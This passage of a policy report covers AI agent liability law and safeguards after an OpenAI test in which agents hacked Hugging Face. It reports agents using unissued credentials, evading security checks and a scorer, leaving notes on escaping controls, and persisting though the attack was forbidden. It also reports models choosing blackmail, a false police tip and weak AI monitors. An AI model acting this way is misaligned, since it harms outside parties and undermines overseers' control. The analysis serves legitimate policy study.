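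AB 316 is narrow because it removes a defence without creating a new right to sue. The purchasing officer would still have to show that somebody breached a duty to her. According to a legislative analysis of the bill, California law already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A developer therefore cannot argue that it owes nothing because the agent acted alone, but it can make Matthias's argument that nobody could have foreseen the agent's action. Part of the responsibility gap therefore remains under AB 316.

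The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal that is only a discussion draft, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

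The European Union considered a directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. The incidents of 2026 have intensified the debate because some of them happened during testing, before any customer had a product to complain about.

### Legal action over the Hugging Face intrusion

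California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, takes the view that the law did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision, but they had injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage.

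LawAI considers the question far from settled. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It doesn't apply if the developer designed the test to elicit such deception. It therefore matters legally whom the agents were trying to fool. They were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, which supports Snow's answer. But they also tried to get past OpenAI's security checks, and the test was meant to elicit hacking rather than deception. LawAI notes that California, New York and Illinois define these incidents identically, so New York's law may not settle the matter either.

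This is a problem for a law meant mainly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, while giving public bodies ways to check. But the state can't check incidents it doesn't know about, and it learned of the year's best-known AI incident because OpenAI and outside investigators chose to publish the details.

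OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI would count only conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but not the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, because filling in a public form doesn't bypass security controls.

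State officials have relied on older laws. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In early August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

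In late September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop further hacking, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The law already holds employers responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a court extended that principle to AI agents, OpenAI's liability would not depend on whether it could have foreseen the attack.

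California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The state wants a court order, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation.

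Bonta's office rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (complaint quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state's best evidence is OpenAI's own admission that it has lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Those cases help show foreseeability only if they came before July, and the complaint lists some that did, including at the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major developer has.

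An attack can involve both AI autonomy and corporate fault, although the complaint presents them as rival explanations. Neither suit has yet led to a reported ruling on how a court would divide the two.

SB 53 could still affect OpenAI because it also requires developers to publish certain risk assessments, and a developer can break that rule even if its models hurt no one. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released new models without publishing assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control.

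### Matching safeguards to the harm

If a fraudster asks a chatbot for help, the company may already have closed his account, or the model may refuse. Both safeguards depend on signs that the user means harm. A manager who tells an agent to cut costs means no harm, so neither a background check nor a filter on requests would stop him, even if the agent then harms people.

Other safeguards have to work when the request is innocent. After the July intrusion, OpenAI said it needed better alignment, stronger protections during tests and closer monitoring, according to KQED. Several of these also help against misuse.

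| Purpose of the safeguard | When a person wants the harm | When the request is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out malicious users | Helps if the developer can identify them | Does nothing |
| Refuse harmful requests | Helps unless the user disguises the request | Helps only if the model also refuses to take such steps on its own |
| Train the agent to give weight to everyone it affects | Helps, because it may refuse to hurt others | Helps, because it may reject a harmful shortcut |
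| Limit what the agent can reach | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Watch what the agent does | Helps if the watcher is not the culprit | Helps if the watcher recognises the problem |
| Let people stop the agent | Helps if somebody honest can do it | Helps if the agent complies |
| Train the agent to obey every order | Makes the harm worse | Helps if somebody gives the right order in time |

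Narrow permissions are especially useful because they do not depend on anyone's intentions. An agent that can cancel subscriptions but cannot change logins will not lock the purchasing officer out, whether the idea came from her manager, a supplier's hidden instruction or the agent itself. However, narrow permissions also limit the work the agent can do, and they protect only as well as the barriers that enforce them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, got in with login details that nobody had given them.

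Monitoring has to keep up with agents that work faster than people can read. Johnson notes that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch their test models, or on written instructions to restrain them. Instructions alone are a weak safeguard. Many models in Anthropic's study still chose blackmail after the researchers had forbidden it. An AI monitor can read everything, but it may interpret the agent's actions too charitably, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it analysed the Hugging Face transcripts.

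Being able to stop an agent helps only if somebody decides to do it, and OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the warning in June. A developer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which warnings halt the work automatically, though false alarms will then interrupt it more often.

### When one protection weakens another

An agent that obeyed every order would avoid one kind of autonomous harm, because it would never override its user, but it would also help any user who ordered it to harm others. In Lynch and colleagues' simulated jobs, Grok 4.3 seldom interfered with its team but usually helped the dishonest founder, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite. Giving an agent firmer principles of its own can therefore protect outsiders from its user while making it more likely to act against a user who has done nothing wrong.

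The conflict is smaller if the agent can refuse without interfering. An agent that declines to falsify records, explains why and leaves the rest to people avoids helping the founder without taking control from him. Refusing in this way does not help when the refusal itself causes harm, as it might for an agent in charge of a hospital's power supply.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse a user's order to do something that would be a crime if a person did it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users but indifferent to the law. The same standard would rule out illegal shortcuts that an agent chose on its own, such as breaking into another company's servers.

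The agent has to give the law more weight than its task. Knowing the law would not be enough, since many of the agents at Hugging Face knew that the attack was not allowed and carried on. Even then, the law permits a good deal of harm. Locking a colleague out of her accounts to meet a savings target may not be a crime, and an agent that serves a government may be serving the people who write the laws.

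Teaching a model to be suspicious involves a similar trade-off. The hackers who used Claude for espionage told it the work was defensive security testing, so a model that doubted such stories would be harder to misuse. But an agent that doubts its users may also doubt an honest manager who tells it the cost-cutting is over. Developers could reduce this conflict by making the agent demand evidence before it does something dangerous, but not before it obeys an instruction to stop.

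Companies also have to decide who can stop an agent. If only the manager can, nobody will stop it when he misuses it. But if the purchasing officer can too, she may stop it just because it is about to drop a supplier she prefers.
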